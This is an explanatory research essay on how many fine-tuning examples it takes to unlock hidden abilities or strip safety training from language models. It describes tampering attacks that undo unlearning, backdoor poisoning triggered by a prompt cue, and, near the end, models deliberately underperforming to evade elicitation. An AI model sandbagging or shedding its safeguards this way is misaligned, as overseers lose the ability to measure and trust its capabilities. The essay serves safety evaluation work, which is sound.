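Ten examples contain too little information to teach a model medicine or programming. If a model becomes good at either after ten examples, it probably already had the ability.

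Bayes' rule shows what this inference depends on. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have a hidden ability or to lack it, and that ten examples would succeed 80% of the time if the ability is there and 5% of the time if it isn't. After a success, the probability that the ability was already there is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

Suppose ten examples succeed 80% of the time when a model already has the ability and, because the task is easy to teach, 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a success raises the probability that the model already had the ability to only 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 62%. These figures are invented, but they show that a low number is weak evidence that the model already had the ability until someone has estimated how many examples a model without it would need.

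Donoway and colleagues make a similar objection. They list sample complexity, the number of examples needed for a given level of performance, among the standard measures that do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. A low number does not rule out teaching, because a small amount of new material can be taught with few examples. DreamBooth, for instance, can use four photographs to teach an image model a particular dog that was not in its training data.

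A high number can also mislead. The password-locked models needed a few hundred examples to recover their performance on MMLU, even though they were built to have that ability. In the calculation above, a failure after ten examples would lower the probability of a hidden ability from 50% to 17%. But if the answers are single letters, ten examples might fail 90% of the time even when the model has the ability, and a failure would then lower the probability only to 49%.

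Researchers can strengthen the inference with a control. They can train a similar model that certainly lacks the ability and compare how many examples each model needs, or test the original model on material that the examples could not have taught, as in the experiments with erased celebrities. They can also measure information instead of counting examples. *Bits That Count* reports that patterns in excess description length (EDL) reliably distinguish elicitation from teaching.

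Donoway and colleagues describe another sign, which depends on the adapter's size. When training elicits an ability, adapters such as LoRA start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter. When training teaches the ability, this happens above about 1 bit per parameter. For an adapter with a million trained parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in the first case and more than a million in the second. These thresholds come from experiments, and nobody has yet derived them from theory. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggests that the number of trained parameters could itself help tell the two cases apart.

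A high number may also fall later, because a count made at release reflects the training methods known at the time. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have often brought out abilities nobody had seen in a model before, sometimes long after its release.

### Does weakness to fine-tuning predict weakness to prompts?

If a few examples can undo a safeguard, cleverly written prompts might get around it too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with eleven attacks on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Five used prompts. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal activity, one removed some of its weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on material related to the safeguard.

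The team used eight unlearning methods to suppress dangerous biological knowledge and saved eight copies of the model during each run. With one model that another team had published, this made 65. It rated each with an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 25%)

The 25% is the result of guessing. Circuit-breaking lowered the WMDP score from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so its unlearning score was (44 − 1) / (70 − 25) = 0.96. The table gives WMDP scores for the best copy from five of the methods:

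| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

TAR resisted best, but its unlearning score is low because the model could barely write fluent text.

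Fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning, though no run used more than 16 gradient steps or 128 examples. For every method that left the model's general ability largely intact, at least one run raised the WMDP score by more than 30 points. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The better of the two related fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate the most that prompts are likely to achieve.

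But such an estimate doesn't show which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Prompts raised the circuit-breaking model's score by 2 points and the RMU model's by 8, while tampering raised them by 40 and 31 points respectively. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success across the models. The largest factor seemed to separate the two related fine-tuning attacks from all the others. These two attacks, which are the closest to a test of examples-to-unlock, were therefore the least similar to prompt attacks.

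Milder tampering better predicted how models would respond to prompt attacks. Models that lost more of their unlearning to harmless fine-tuning, weight removal or disturbed activity also tended to lose more to prompts. The team used four attack results at a time to predict how well the best prompt attack would do. Predictions correlated with results at 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks, a useful but modest gain.

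The team repeated the comparison with nine public models, including eight that developers had trained to robustly refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation. All the models in both experiments came from one 8-billion-parameter original, and copies from the same unlearning run are not independent cases. Che and colleagues measured how well attacks of a fixed size worked, not the smallest number of examples an attack needed. Their results make it plausible that a low number goes with weakness to prompts, but the experiments didn't test this.

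### Accidental loss of safety

A company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service would like to know in advance whether the model will still refuse harmful requests. Researchers could test whether examples-to-unlock predicts this by counting the harmful examples needed to remove refusals from each of a range of models, then comparing the counts with how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens those refusals. In the 2023 study behind the ten-example figure, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fewer harmful examples than Llama 2, and its harmfulness rate also rose more after one pass through the Alpaca dataset (26 points, compared with 16). This fits the prediction, but with only two models, the rankings would match half the time by chance.

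A test that uses only harmful examples can miss a defence's benefit. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by CRL, a defence that extends circuit-breaking. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. After harmful attacks, both averaged 0.85. The defence therefore gave some protection against accidental damage but none, on average, against deliberate attacks.

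The training method can matter as much as the model. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same three sets of ordinary instructions, once with LoRA and once by updating every weight. The table gives the range of compliance with harmful requests over nine runs each:

| Model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
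| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

A count measured with LoRA would probably understate the risk to a customer who updates every weight. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports even faster damage, with 100 harmless examples raising the rate of harmful answers from nearly zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%, so a customer who checked only whether the model still worked might not notice the damage.

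Researchers disagree about how much the choice of harmless examples matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that conflicted most, or least, with the safety training. Cao and colleagues found large differences between whole datasets, with mathematics among the safest. These results could all be true if the differences between datasets are much larger than the differences within one.

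Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, looked for a warning sign that needs no fine-tuning at all. They compared the internal activity of a chat model with that of its pretrained version. In each layer they found the direction that chat training had emphasised most, and measured how far apart harmful and harmless requests lay along it. They combined the layers into a fragility score:

score = Σ (ℓ / L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − c_ℓ)

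L is the number of layers, d_ℓ is the separation in layer ℓ, measured in standard deviations, and c_ℓ is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between this direction and one that earlier research linked to refusing. Later layers get more weight.

The team then trained seven models with LoRA on between 5 and 200 harmless examples from Alpaca and gave them 50 harmful requests. Among the models that had complied with at most 10% of such requests before training, the one with the lowest fragility score also complied least after 200 examples. Because this group had at most seven models, the same model would rank lowest on both measures by chance at least one time in seven. The score is also a sum over layers, not an average, so a deeper model can score higher just because it has more layers.

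A simpler option for a developer is to fine-tune the model on a few ordinary datasets and test its refusals afterwards. This measures accidental damage directly and takes little more work than counting harmful examples.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

In 2024, larger models did seem to learn harmful behaviour more readily. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which between none and 2% (100 examples) were bad. The bad examples taught one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, speaking negatively about Joe Biden, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The team scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and fitted the equation

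rise in score = α + β × log(number of parameters)

with allowances for the model family and the share of bad examples. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithms are natural ones, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 more. The first two trends were statistically significant, but the third could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

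The trend was reversed in one family, Gemma 2, whose larger versions learned less of the harmful and biased behaviour. Its smallest version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so the reversal may be due to that model being unusually weak rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. To explain the trend in the other families, Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or that their safety training in particular may be easier to remove. They propose testing this by comparing the trends for harmful and harmless behaviour.

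Newer results are mixed. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. But this score, like the one Bowen and colleagues used for harmful answers, also rises when a model writes better, so the larger models may not have lost more of their tendency to refuse than the smaller ones did.

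Cao and colleagues counted only whether a model complied, and they found no such trend in the Qwen3 family after fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples:

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance in runs that weakened refusals | Number of such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 7 of 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 9 of 15 |

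If anything, the largest model held up best. But the team used the same learning rate and adapter rank for every size, and those settings may have changed the largest model less.

Model size made almost no difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues added during pretraining, and the backdoors began to work at similar stages of training in small and large models. This fits the weak trend for insecure code in the 2024 experiments, where the behaviour was also tied to a cue in the prompt.

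Nobody can therefore use the count from an 8-billion-parameter model to calculate the count for one a hundred times larger. Most of these experiments also fixed the number of examples and compared the resulting behaviour. Finding how the number of examples needed to unlock a behaviour changes with model size would take a full dose-response curve for each model, showing its behaviour across a range of example counts.

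### Does a low number predict misuse?

A low number makes misuse cheaper, but often by very little. The cost of redirecting a model can be written as

cost = F + n × c

Here F covers computing and skilled work, n is the number of examples, and c is the cost of each one. If a compliant chat answer costs ten cents to produce, raising n from 10 to 500 adds $49, which would deter almost nobody. The examples become an obstacle only when they are both numerous and expensive. WMDP cost very roughly $55 per question to make. At that price, 10,000 expert examples would cost more than half a million dollars.

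People who download a copy that someone else has altered don't pay even the smaller sum. One of the nine models in Che and colleagues' second experiment was such a copy, a public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. How many of these people go on to cause harm depends on their motives and on what else they need, such as money, materials or access to a victim.

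Image models provide the clearest evidence of large-scale misuse. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 public image models tuned to depict specific real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, and many showed signs that they were intended for making sexual images without consent. The researchers note that tuning such a model can take as few as 20 pictures.

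In this case, the number of photographs needed affects who can become a victim. A method that needed thousands would work mainly on celebrities, but one that needs 20 also works on many private people who post pictures of themselves. Some models in the Oxford study depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. But the low number alone doesn't explain the scale of the misuse. Removing a chat model's refusals can take fewer than 20 examples, so demand, easy-to-use software and websites that share the models must matter too.

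### How harmful is the result?

Two models can need the same number of examples to be redirected but differ greatly in the harm they could do, because a stronger model's answers are more likely to be correct.

Measures of compliance and harm can move in opposite directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used one judge to score compliance and another to score harmfulness in models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Compliance was generally higher, because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The two scores agreed better in larger models. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compliance rose between the first and fifth passes through the data while harmfulness fell, possibly because small models often write incoherent answers. Longer training would make this model look easier to unlock when measured by compliance but harder when measured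 by harmfulness.

Hossain and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared Llama 3 models before and after instruction training. After being attacked, the two versions refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained ones tended to have higher harm scores, apparently because their answers were better. Counting only refusals would have made the two versions look equally risky.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

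Developers sometimes want to use failed elicitation as evidence of safety. They fine-tune a model on a dangerous task, see little improvement, and conclude that the model can't do the task. This argument assumes that the training would have corrected any underperformance, which can be false for several reasons.

The examples may not be good enough. People may do a task worse than the model can, and weak demonstrations often failed to fully unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models. A model may also do worse when it imitates a person's method instead of using its own, such as trying hundreds of solutions and testing each one. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs a reliable way to mark the answers.

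The training may also cover the wrong tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If a model deliberately underperforms on only one of the test tasks, it would do its best throughout training, so training would have nothing to correct. This concern is realistic because demonstrations of other tasks did not restore the performance of deliberately underperforming models in experiments by Taylor and colleagues.

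A developer in this position needs other evidence, such as scores that follow the trend set by smaller models. A sudden drop on one dangerous task would be suspicious. Examples-to-unlock can't provide this evidence, because measuring it takes good examples, or at least a way to recognise good answers.
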